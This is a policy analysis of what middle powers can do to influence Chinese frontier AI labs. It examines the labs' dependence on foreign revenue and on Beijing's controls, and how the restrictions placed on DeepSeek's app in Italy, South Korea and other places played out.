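# What middle powers can do about Chinese frontier AI developers

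## What is a middle power, and what would count as influence over a Chinese AI lab?

In the politics of AI, a middle power is a state other than the United States and China with enough wealth, technology or diplomatic standing to act on AI in its own right. Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, the UK, Italy, Australia, Canada and Singapore all qualify. Taiwan belongs in the group too, whatever one thinks of its legal status, because its factories make most of the world's advanced chips. These middle powers often have different ways to influence a Chinese AI company. The Netherlands has a company whose machines chipmakers cannot replace, Singapore has customers and working relations with both Washington and Beijing, and the UK has a government institute that tests AI models.

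Between them, these governments have restricted the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, withheld chipmaking equipment, screened research partnerships, invited Chinese officials to AI safety summits and hosted talks between scientists. It is hard to tell whether any of these measures changed what a Chinese lab built, when it built it or how safely it released it. Judging this requires knowing who the labs are, what they depend on and who else has power over them.

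### The labs in late 2026

A frontier lab is a developer whose best models come close to the strongest in the world. China has at least six.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, is a convenient indicator of where Chinese labs stand. In July 2026 it launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training, which store what it has learned). Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that K3 ranked third on the index of the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers in a blind comparison preferred it to every leading American model for building web interfaces, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, had not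 expected a Chinese lab to get that close for at least another six months, according to Gordon (2026) in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*. A successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in October. It scored eleven points higher than K3 but entered the index one place lower, in fourth, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), because the American labs had also improved their models.

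DeepSeek, an offshoot of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, became famous in early 2025, when its V3 and R1 models matched American ones on what the company said was a tiny budget. By October 2026 it was raising at least $12 billion in a round backed by the internet company Tencent (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, drew attention in June with GLM-5.2, which is particularly good at coding, but the company's shares fell 40% in two days when Kimi K3 came out. MiniMax works on sound and video as well as text. Its H3 model, launched in July, generates video clips of up to 15 seconds with their own audio (Liu, 2026, *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*).

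The other two are part of very large companies. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, has the Qwen team, and outside developers have made more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined. AI Singapore, a national programme, worked with Alibaba to build one of these variants, a Qwen-based model for South-East Asian languages. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao, which had over 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026).

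### What a lab needs

A Chinese AI lab needs chips, money, researchers, users and its government's permission to operate. A foreign state has leverage over the lab when it can change the lab's decisions by giving or withholding one of these.

Chips supply compute, the computing capacity that a lab uses to train a model and then run it for customers. Chinese labs are short of compute. The analyst Grace Shao told Gordon that they are also short of capital and talent, and that many of them are careful with what they have.

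Funding gives outsiders less leverage. Tencent is backing DeepSeek, and Moonshot, which a private funding round valued at about $50 billion, hopes to list in Hong Kong early in 2027. A finance ministry in London or Tokyo has no obvious way to interfere with either plan. Leverage over researchers varies. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Carnegie Mellon in the United States as well as at Tsinghua in China. But much of China's AI elite has risen to prominence since ChatGPT appeared, mostly inside Chinese technology giants and startups, according to a Bloomberg report that InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) relayed in Ukrainian. Refusing visas has little effect on researchers who trained and work in China.

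Users matter most for what follows, because they can reach a Chinese model in three different ways. First, they can use the lab's own app or website. Second, they can pay for an API, which lets another company's software send requests to the model on servers run by the developer or another firm. Labs usually charge for API use by the token, a fragment of a word. In July, a million tokens of output, or roughly 750,000 words, cost $15 on Kimi K3 and $50 on Anthropic's Fable.

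Users can also download a model if the lab releases open weights, which means publishing the model's parameters as files. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, or train it further for a special purpose, without the developer. For a model the size of Kimi K3, that takes an organisation with a large stock of chips. Almost all Chinese labs release models this way. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) cites a Chinese ministry's count of more than 10 billion downloads worldwide, and explains that the companies still hope to earn money from cloud services and customisation.

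How a Chinese model reaches its users determines whether a foreign government is dealing with the lab. When the US Congress asked Airbnb about its use of Chinese models, the company replied that it used a limited number, all open-source, and ran them through approved American providers. In such an arrangement, the Chinese lab need not have a contract, see any data or collect a fee, so a government may have nothing to take away from it.

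Middle powers can also depend on Chinese labs. Z.ai courts governments that want "sovereign AI", meaning models that run on domestic hardware under local control. It announced GLM-5.2 days after American officials had briefly cut some foreign users off from Anthropic's best models, and it took advantage of the timing. A middle power considering restrictions on a Chinese lab may also have in mind that it could one day want an alternative to an American one.

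### Beijing's hold on the labs

Only Beijing can give the last item on the list, permission. Chinese rules require providers to file a generative AI service with the authorities if it could shape public opinion or mobilise people. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 748 services on the national register at the end of 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) recorded another 48 for January and February, and its next entry recorded 72 more for March and April, bringing the total to about 868. Older rules add a security assessment for recommendation algorithms that could likewise shape public opinion, and a filing duty for both the firms that supply the technology behind synthetic text, images and voices and those that offer it to the public, according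 to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey by Chinese lawyers.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, is in charge and can order a product off the market without going to court. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026), following The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, reported that the regulator summoned seven Chinese labs in September 2026. Anthropic had accused the seven of passing their customers' requests to its Claude models and collecting the answers, a practice known as distillation. Although Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of the roughly 190 million exchanges Anthropic counted, the regulator concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, because the examples in Anthropic's report suggested that those two had sent sensitive Chinese user data abroad. The regulator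 was concerned about data leaving China and does not seem to have minded the copying much.

The episode also shows foreign governments that information from abroad can prompt a Chinese lab's regulator to act quickly when it concerns something the regulator already cares about. Anthropic published on 10 September, and by 22 September Chinese officials had questioned staff at both labs.

Beijing also decides whether the labs' staff may travel abroad. Shortly after R1 made DeepSeek well known, its staff began handing in their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by May 2026 people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for trips abroad. In September, the requirement began to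 cover the spouses and children of some executives, according to InternetUA's account of later Bloomberg reporting.

A new regulation adds formal exit bans to these instructions. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), allows ministries to stop a citizen from leaving if that person has broken export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. This ban has no stated time limit, whereas others in the same article last six months to three years, and the authorities need not tell the person about it if doing so could affect national security. The official English notice, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), omits the clause. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs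 to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will know how widely officials use it only once there are cases. If a government invites a DeepSeek engineer to a meeting in London or Ottawa, Beijing could use the regulation to stop the engineer from going.

Moving abroad does not put a company out of Beijing's reach either. Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and had its headquarters in Singapore when Meta bought it for $2 billion. On 27 April 2026, China's planning agency prohibited the deal in a one-line statement and told the parties to withdraw from it (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks this is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under rules dating from 2021. Chinese authorities had also barred the co-founders from leaving the country.

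China's outbound investment regulations, in force since July 2026, restrict some less visible ways of moving technology abroad. According to the translated excerpts in Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations*, Chinese investors may not use staff postings, technical advice or training courses to transfer prohibited technology to another country, and need authorisation to transfer restricted technology in these ways. Under Article 22, anyone in China who is investigated by foreign judicial or law-enforcement authorities must follow Chinese law on secrecy, data and technology exports before handing over evidence, and must get official permission where the law requires it. Tracking People's Daily interprets this as a veto over what foreign courts and regulators can see.

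Holding people this tightly has drawbacks. Damien Ma of Carnegie China, whom Nusca quotes, argues that incentives keep talent better than coercion does, and Bloomberg's reporters suggest that ambitious researchers may now leave early in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission. That could help countries that want to hire them. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* urges Australia and its partners to compete for talent with funding and a sense of civic purpose rather than with coercion, as China does.

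### How to recognise influence

A government that wants to affect a lab under this kind of supervision can do one of three things. The first is to withhold an input, such as a machine, a chip, a research grant or a visa. This works if the lab cannot get the input elsewhere or learn to do without it, but labs do adapt to shortages. Moonshot says it made K3's computing 250% more efficient while short of hardware. Withholding is also a poor way to get a lab to make a specific change. A lab with fewer chips may build less, or later, but the shortage gives it no reason to test its models more carefully.

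A government can instead set conditions on access to its market. For example, it can let a lab sell to hospitals or keep its app in app stores only if the lab stores data locally or passes a test. A big advantage of conditions is that they can address safety directly. A lab will meet them if the market is worth more to it than the effort of complying.

A state with nothing to give or take away can still use persuasion, which relies on evidence, argument and personal standing. It can try to persuade a lab's researchers or the officials above them. The officials may often be the better audience, given how much they control.

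Whichever method a government picks, it has influenced a lab if the measure reached the lab, the lab changed a decision about training, release or safety, and the lab would not have made that change anyway.

Suppose a country called Norland tells an imaginary Chinese lab, Lantern, that Norland's hospitals may buy access to its API only if Lantern publishes the results of a test for whether its models help people make biological weapons. Eight months later, Lantern publishes such results alongside a new model, and Norland's ministers say the rule worked. They may be right, but if the hospitals had been running Lantern's downloaded weights on a local firm's servers all along, Lantern had no sales to lose and may have published the results without knowing about the rule.

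If Lantern did have sales in Norland and its lawyers did read the rule, the next question is what Lantern did differently. If it wrote up a test that it already ran on every model, Norland gained a document, which may well be worth having, but the rule did not change the model. If a bad result led Lantern to delay the release by three weeks and retrain the model, Lantern changed a decision. Even then, something other than the rule could have caused the change. China's own regulator might have asked for the same test in the spring, or two rivals might have begun publishing theirs. Norland's claim is stronger if Lantern tested only the versions it sold there, or if similar labs without customers in Norland did not do the same.

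In real cases, that last question is often hard to answer. When Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed cybersecurity data from parts of the process and said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a comparable version without the safeguards. A Chinese lab had therefore given up some capability for the sake of safety. China Daily mentions no government, foreign or Chinese, that had asked for this. Moonshot may have had its own reasons for caution, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and its regulator had begun investigating it only a month before. A middle power that had called for such a limit in August would be tempted to claim credit for the release, but the timing alone would not show that it had influenced Moonshot.

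## How much do Chinese labs depend on foreign customers?

How much a lab would mind losing a foreign market depends on what it earns there and on who else pays for its research. MiniMax and Z.ai have had to publish accounts since they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The only sources on the other labs' finances are press reports, company statements and analysts' estimates.

### What MiniMax would lose

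MiniMax is the most useful case because it sells a lot abroad and publishes how much. According to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the company took in $116.6 million in the first half of 2026, of which $70.8 million, or 60.8%, came from outside mainland China. A year earlier the foreign share was 71.8%. It fell because sales in mainland China grew more than fivefold, while foreign sales more than tripled.

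MiniMax earned three-fifths of its revenue abroad, but threatening that revenue may put only limited pressure on the company, because sales paid for very little of its research and development (R&D). It spent $296.9 million on R&D in the same six months, about two and a half times its revenue. Most of what customers paid went on serving them, chiefly on rented computers, which left a gross profit of 17.9% of revenue.

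Suppose that every customer outside mainland China had left at the start of the year. If MiniMax earns the same margin everywhere, its loss over the half-year would have been

$70.8 million × 17.9% ≈ $12.7 million of gross profit,

which is about 4% of its R&D spending. MiniMax had $1,322.8 million in cash and similar assets at the end of June. Its adjusted loss for the half-year, which leaves out share-based pay, listing costs and changes in the book value of some financial liabilities, was $293.0 million. At that rate the cash would last about 27 months. Without the foreign customers, the half-yearly loss would rise to about $305.7 million and the cash would last about 26 months. Losing the whole world outside mainland China would cost MiniMax one month.

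Margins surely vary. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax had a gross margin of 69.4% on its API and other business services and only 4.7% on its apps, and about half of the business revenue came from abroad. But this doesn't change the result much, because MiniMax's entire gross profit for the first half of 2026 was $20.8 million, or 7% of its R&D spending. Unless MiniMax was selling at a loss inside China, it could not have lost more gross profit than that by losing its foreign customers, and its cash would still have lasted 25 months.

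The 27-month figure is rougher because some spending does not immediately appear in the adjusted loss. Prepayments, receivables and similar assets grew by about $249 million during the half-year. But MiniMax raised about HK$15.9 billion (US$2.0 billion) after costs by selling new shares and bonds in July, more than it had in the bank. At the first half's rate of loss, its cash would then last more than five years, with or without foreign customers.

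### Which countries the money comes from

"Outside mainland China" includes the United States, so a middle power needs a finer breakdown. MiniMax's draft listing prospectus gives one for the first nine months of 2025, when the company's revenue was $53.4 million. The table uses figures from the prospectus chapter *Financial Information*. The last two rows are calculated by subtracting the figures for individual countries from the regional totals.

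| Location of customer | Revenue, January–September 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | $14.4m | 26.9% |
| Singapore | $13.0m | 24.3% |
| United States | $10.9m | 20.4% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | $8.1m | 15.2% |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific | $5.3m | 9.9% |
| Rest of the Americas | $1.7m | 3.3% |

Singapore has only about six million people, yet it seems to have bought nearly as much from MiniMax as all of mainland China. The reason is probably how MiniMax assigns sales to countries. It uses the billing address for apps and the place of incorporation for business customers, and neither shows where people use the models.

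Much of MiniMax's Singapore revenue probably comes from a single advertising business. MiniMax's *Accountants' Report on Historical Financial Information* lists an unnamed "Customer C" that paid $9.4 million in 2024. That is more than MiniMax earned in mainland China ($9.2 million), the United States ($5.0 million) or all other countries except Singapore combined ($4.9 million), so if Customer C pays from one place, that place is Singapore. It is also more than MiniMax's total API and enterprise revenue in 2024 ($8.7 million), so at least some of the money must have come through the apps. The apps' only business with large corporate customers is advertising. Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters, and its Chinese version earned $14.6 million from advertisements in 2024, and MiniMax sells such advertising through an intermediary platform.

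Customer C could be a group of related companies in several countries, which would weaken the argument. If Customer C is a single firm in Singapore, it accounted for 60% of the Singapore revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and the people who saw its advertisements could have been anywhere.

Revenue from outside mainland China and the United States was $28.1 million, or 53% of the total. Without Customer C, it was $20.3 million, or 38%. Both figures are upper limits for middle powers, since they include Hong Kong and more than 200 other places, some of them neither rich nor influential. If the same pattern held in the first half of 2026, all middle powers together brought in at most $51 million. At the average margin, that is about $9 million of gross profit, equal to 3% of R&D spending.

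A single government has much less leverage. Canada accounts for at most $1.7 million in the table, a figure that also covers Brazil and the rest of the Americas. South Korea, Australia, Japan and Taiwan share $5.3 million with India and Hong Kong. The UK, Germany, France, Spain, Ireland, Israel and Turkey together account for at most $8.1 million. If any one of these countries had told MiniMax in 2025 to test its models more carefully or leave, the company could have left with little effect on its research budget.

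### What the calculation leaves out

For at least three reasons, foreign customers are worth more to a lab than the cash they bring in this year, which is all the calculation counts.

One is growth. *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, a report by the Chinese business news outlet LatePost, puts MiniMax's annualised revenue in August 2026 at more than $800 million. Annualised revenue usually means a month's sales multiplied by twelve, but some companies count only recurring income such as subscriptions, and LatePost notes that MiniMax has not made clear which it means. If the figure is roughly right, MiniMax earned more than half as much in August as in the whole first half of the year. At the first half's gross margin and foreign share of revenue, foreign customers would now bring in about $87 million of gross profit a year. That is 15% of R&D spending at the first half's pace, up from 4%. R&D spending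 will probably grow too, but a threat to MiniMax's foreign sales was clearly more serious in autumn 2026 than in spring.

Investors, who currently pay for the labs' research, also care about growth. MiniMax sold new shares in July at HK$268 each, which valued the company at about US$12 billion, roughly fifty times its annualized first-half revenue. Investors paid that price because they expect MiniMax to sell far more in future, and they might expect less if several rich countries closed their markets.

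A ban that barely affected MiniMax's sales could still be expensive if it frightened shareholders before the company's bonds fall due in 2027. The bonds have a face value of HK$6.5 billion (about US$830 million), and holders can swap them for shares at HK$335 each. If the shares stay below that price, holders will want cash instead, and MiniMax will have to repay the $830 million. That is more than sixty times the $12.7 million of gross profit in the worked example.

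Share prices in this business can change sharply within days. Z.ai sold new shares on 13 July. Four days later, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Z.ai's shares fell by 40%. If Z.ai had waited a week, it would have raised much less money or had to sell a larger part of the company to raise the same amount. No government has shown that it can cause a similar fall in a Chinese lab's share price.

Labs also learn from their users. MiniMax tells investors that feedback from the users of its apps helps it improve its products quickly. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) describes how the company collects records of long, multi-step tasks through its developer community and industry partners and uses them in training. Before releasing GLM-5.3-Flash in August, Z.ai put the model anonymously on OpenRouter, an American marketplace for API access, and on the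 coding tool OpenCode. Developers ran more than 62 trillion tokens through it in six days. A lab that lost its foreign users would lose some of this testing on real work.

It is hard to say how much that matters. Z.ai also says that its models now write problems for one another and check the answers, and that its software agents build the practice environments in which later models train. The more training material a lab can make this way, the less it needs from foreign users. Chinese labs also get feedback from their many users in China.

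### Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai does not publish a geographical split of its revenue. The notes to its accounts divide revenue only by how customers receive the models, with 86.5% coming from cloud services in the first half of 2026 and 13.5% from installations on customers' own premises. Its total gross profit still puts a limit on how much foreign customers could have contributed to R&D. Z.ai had revenue of RMB 953.9 million ($142 million), gross profit of RMB 251.6 million and R&D spending of RMB 2,131 million ($317 million). If it had lost every customer, including the Chinese ones, it would have lost gross profit equal to 12% of its R&D spending. Foreign customers can have contributed only part of that.

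Z.ai also held RMB 4.0 billion in cash at the end of June, and its July share sale raised another RMB 27.2 billion before costs. Together, these funds would last nearly eight years at the first half's rate of adjusted loss, or about seven years if Z.ai had no customers at all.

But as with MiniMax, sales have since grown enormously. Z.ai's annualised revenue reached $1.6 billion in August, according to LatePost. At the first half's gross margin of 26.4%, that would yield about $420 million a year in gross profit, or two-thirds of R&D spending at the first half's pace. If Z.ai sustains that revenue and much of it comes from abroad, foreign customers will soon be paying for a good deal of its research. A government would want to find out how much comes from abroad before threatening Z.ai with the loss of a market.

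Moonshot probably depends on foreign customers more than Z.ai does. It has said that its foreign revenue overtook its domestic revenue in early 2026. Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reports that the company filed confidentially, so there were no public accounts to check this against when it applied to list in Hong Kong. The comparison may also be out of date, because Moonshot's sales have grown so much since. The Next Web's *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* gives annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June, and Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' finances, puts annualised revenue at $1 billion in August.

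If half of the $1 billion comes from foreign customers and Moonshot keeps the same share of that money as Z.ai does, losing those customers would cost it roughly $130 million a year. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in its last completed funding round, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI plans to file Hong Kong IPO in August IFR reports*, and hopes to raise about $3 billion more by listing. It could also replace some of the lost customers, because after K3 came out it was so short of computing capacity that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers.

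Moonshot is also trying to earn money from customers it does not serve itself. Anyone can download K3's weights, but Moonshot wants the biggest cloud companies to pay if they sell the model. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) describes talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about sharing the revenue if they host Kimi. Tencent Technology, a Chinese news service, reported that Moonshot was asking for a 30% share. K3's licence presumably restricts large hosts from reselling the model, since these companies would be unlikely to discuss paying for something they could use for free.

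Such deals would make Moonshot's foreign income larger and harder for a middle power to influence. If a hospital in Leeds used Kimi through Microsoft, Moonshot's share of the fee would come from an American company. The British government could still tell the hospital to stop, but Moonshot might not be able to see from its accounts that it had lost British business. The American government could also end the arrangement, whatever the British government wanted.

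### The labs with other sources of money

DeepSeek, whose app several governments have restricted, relied very little on revenue from customers for most of its history. According to The Information, its revenue was about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, ten times its revenue for all of 2025. Its first outside funding round, also in 2026, raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), over a hundred times its revenue in those seven months. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan himself.

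The terms of that round also protect DeepSeek from nervous investors. Most of them had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, and they have no votes and cannot withdraw for five years. Only China's state-backed AI fund invested directly and has voting rights. Apart from that fund, investors upset by a foreign ban could therefore do little about it.

DeepSeek does not seem to have been desperate for its second funding round either. In July it told prospective investors that it was pausing the round after posts about it spread online, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). By October it had resumed fundraising and was seeking at least $12 billion.

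Customers are beginning to matter more even to DeepSeek. Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue reached $1 billion in September, after it raised its prices. DeepSeek also keeps a much larger share of its revenue than MiniMax or Z.ai. Its gross margin was 44.6% overall and 82.9% on API services in the first seven months of the year, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan*. At the overall margin, $1 billion of sales would leave about $450 million a year for research and other costs. That would help, but it is less than a tenth of what DeepSeek was trying to raise in October.

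Alibaba and ByteDance fund their models from their other businesses. Alibaba can offer Qwen through its cloud service and its shopping site Taobao, and ByteDance has TikTok. Sacra points out that such companies can subsidise AI on a scale that startups find hard to match. ByteDance has cut API prices to as little as $0.02 per million tokens, so revenue can hardly be its reason for selling at that price. Alibaba also helps fund a competitor, Moonshot, as one of its investors.

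A government that wanted to put financial pressure on the developers of Qwen or Doubao would therefore have to threaten Alibaba's or ByteDance's other business in its country. For ByteDance, that means TikTok, which has far more foreign users than any Chinese chatbot. Threatening TikTok might give the government real leverage, but it would turn a request about AI safety into a dispute about a social network, with many more people involved on both sides.

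### Who would be hurt, and how soon

MiniMax and Moonshot have the most to lose if they are shut out of foreign markets, especially in 2027. Moonshot hopes to list early that year, and investors will want to know whether its foreign sales can continue. MiniMax has to repay or convert its bonds the same year. If a group of countries with large markets made a credible threat to shut them out before those dates, a lower share price could cost either company hundreds of millions of dollars, though lost sales would not force either to stop a training run.

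Z.ai has enough cash to last for years at its recent rate of spending. It would run short sooner if it began spending its new revenue on larger models and then lost much of that revenue. If DeepSeek lost its foreign customers, its founder, its investors and the Chinese state fund could still pay for its next model. Losing foreign AI customers alone might never affect the research budgets for Qwen and Doubao.

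These estimates are for a complete loss of foreign markets, including the American one. A single middle power can only threaten to cut off its own market, which was worth at most a few million dollars to MiniMax in 2025, excluding advertising revenue from Singapore. To keep even a small market, a lab might still agree to a minor request, such as storing data locally or publishing a test it has already run. But it has little financial reason to delay a model or train it differently.

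## What did the restrictions on DeepSeek's app achieve?

DeepSeek released its chatbot app worldwide on 15 January 2025, and within about a month four middle powers had restricted it. Italy and South Korea acted under data protection law, which let them demand changes from the company. Taiwan and Australia told their officials to stop using the app, despite Beijing's protests, but made no demands of DeepSeek.

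### Italy's order

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January to ask what personal data it collected and on what legal basis, whether it stored the data in China, and what information it used to train its models. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to it.

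The GDPR applies to a company outside the EU that offers a service to people inside it. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order that followed, notes that the website still opened in Italy and that registered users could still log in. The Garante found that DeepSeek had not answered the regulator's main questions and had no representative in the EU. The privacy policy was available only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of personal data, and DeepSeek kept the data in China without the safeguards that the GDPR requires. The Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately.

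Defying such an order is a crime in Italy and can also bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But DeepSeek has no offices outside China, so Italy would have trouble collecting a fine.

The order also did little to stop Italians from using the chatbot. DeepSeek had removed the app from the stores before the Garante issued the order, and people who had already downloaded the app could keep using it. According to Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, the Garante wrote to an association of internet providers about the violation, but no Italian law allowed it to make providers block the website, as they must do with pirated football streams. The Garante hoped for help from AGCom, the communications regulator, which has more tools. In November 2025 AGCom took the view that the EU's Digital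 Services Act, a law on online platforms, covered DeepSeek, and reserved the right to act.

DeepSeek's website was still working in December 2025. Officials from Italy's competition authority typed in a question in Italian that month, as part of a separate investigation, and received a reply.

*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a survey of regulators' responses to the company, reports that the ban was still in force a year after the order. Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull’attività 2025* (2026), a summary of the authority's work published in July, lists the order among the authority's main actions and mentions neither a fine nor a decision to lift the order.

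### South Korea's suspension

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) sent DeepSeek its first questions on 31 January, the day after the Italian order. It used email because DeepSeek had no representative in the country. The commission soon found that the app was sending user data to Volcano, a cloud platform run by ByteDance, without proper consent. Asia Business Daily reports that the data included what people typed into the chatbot.

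DeepSeek admitted that it had partly neglected Korean law and appointed a legal agent in the country. It stopped new downloads on 15 February at the commission's request. Existing users kept the app, and the website stayed open, according to Benzinga (2025).

The commission then inspected the service and encouraged DeepSeek to fix problems along the way. It had inspected six large AI services the year before, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, as Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* explains. By the time it published its findings on 24 April, DeepSeek had already made several changes:

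- On 17 March it gave users a way to keep their prompts out of the training data.
- On 28 March it submitted a privacy policy in Korean. The old policy had said that DeepSeek collected users' keystroke patterns. The company told investigators that it had written this before deciding what to collect, and had never gathered such data.
- On 10 April it stopped sending prompts to Volcano.
- It added an age check, because its terms excluded children under 14 but nothing stopped them from signing up. It also repaired several security flaws, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

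The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts already sent to Volcano, find a legal basis for sending data abroad and strengthen its security. If DeepSeek accepted within ten days, the recommendations would have the force of an official order (Radio Free Asia, *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025). If it refused, the commission might open a formal investigation (Lee, *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea*, 2025).

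Four days later, on 28 April, DeepSeek told the commission that it had complied and let Koreans download the app again. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that it accepted them only partially. The commission required a compliance report within 60 days and planned inspections at least twice a year.

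The case seems to have ended well for the commission. It presented its findings in November 2025 during the final of a government competition for good administration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*, which lists the case as concluded on that date.

### Why did Korea get more than Italy?

The obvious explanation is that Korea negotiated with DeepSeek and Italy did not. The Korean commission could talk to a local agent, let DeepSeek fix one problem at a time and was willing to let the app return. Italy's Garante imposed a ban two days after first questioning the company.

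None of this explains the difference very well. The Garante had banned ChatGPT in March 2023 and lifted the ban within weeks, once OpenAI had improved its privacy notices and let users opt out of training. DeepSeek could have expected the same treatment, although it may have been discouraged because the Garante still fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 for its early practices.

The local agent probably made the Korean talks easier, but DeepSeek appointed one only after the commission had contacted it, which suggests the company had already decided to cooperate by then.

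Christakis and Raj attribute some of the difference to Korea's reputation for tough enforcement. The commission had fined the Chinese shopping site AliExpress 1.97 billion won in 2024, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. That is less than a tenth of the Garante's fine against OpenAI, which OpenAI appealed. If DeepSeek mainly feared fines, we would expect it to have been more careful with Italy than with Korea.

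Three later European cases suggest that what a regulator asks for matters more. Greece's data protection authority was investigating whether DeepSeek had a representative in the EU, as the GDPR requires, and issued an interim ruling on 21 May 2025. A week later, DeepSeek told the authority that it had appointed a firm in Vienna, and the authority closed that part of its investigation the next day. Greece has a much smaller population than Italy, but any company could meet its demand by hiring a representative.

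On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked for much more. DeepSeek had to withdraw its app from German stores, stop sending data to China, or prove that the data were as safe there as the GDPR requires. Any Chinese company would struggle to prove this, because Chinese authorities have extensive rights to access data. DeepSeek did none of the three. In June the commissioner notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content under the Digital Services Act. Such a notice does not oblige a store to remove an app, and both companies kept it.

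Apple and Google may also have had doubts about the law. Christakis and Raj argue that Berlin relied on the wrong part of the GDPR. Under guidelines from the EU's board of data protection authorities, the GDPR's rules on transfers to other countries do not cover a foreign company that collects data directly from its users. DeepSeek would still have to meet the GDPR's other requirements, such as keeping the data secure.

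The third case took place in Italy, so it is the best comparison with the Garante's order. The competition authority, AGCM, opened a case in April 2025 because it thought DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots sometimes make. DeepSeek did not respond to the first notice, so AGCM published it in its bulletin in June. By September, the company had a law firm in Milan and was offering changes. In December, AGCM made the changes binding and closed the case without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law (AGCM, 2025).

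DeepSeek promised to show permanent warnings in Italian and to translate its terms of use. The warnings had appeared by the end of April 2026, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026). DeepSeek was improving its service for Italians at the request of one Italian authority even though another had told it to stop processing their data.

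| Regulator | What it wanted from DeepSeek | What DeepSeek did |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, data protection | Stop processing the data of people in Italy | Kept its website open to them |
| South Korea, data protection | Clearer policies, a training opt-out, an age check, a legal basis for sending data abroad | Made most or all of the changes |
| Greece, data protection | Appoint a representative in the EU | Appointed one within a week |
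| Berlin, data protection | Withdraw the app, stop sending data to China or prove the data safe there | Did not comply |
| Italy, competition | Warn users about false answers | Agreed after five months |

DeepSeek complied with demands that were easy to meet and refused those that would have required it to leave a market or rebuild its service outside China. The Korean commission asked for a legal basis for sending data abroad, so DeepSeek could keep sending it if it found one. This explanation fits all five cases, but five is a small sample and the regulators also differed in other ways.

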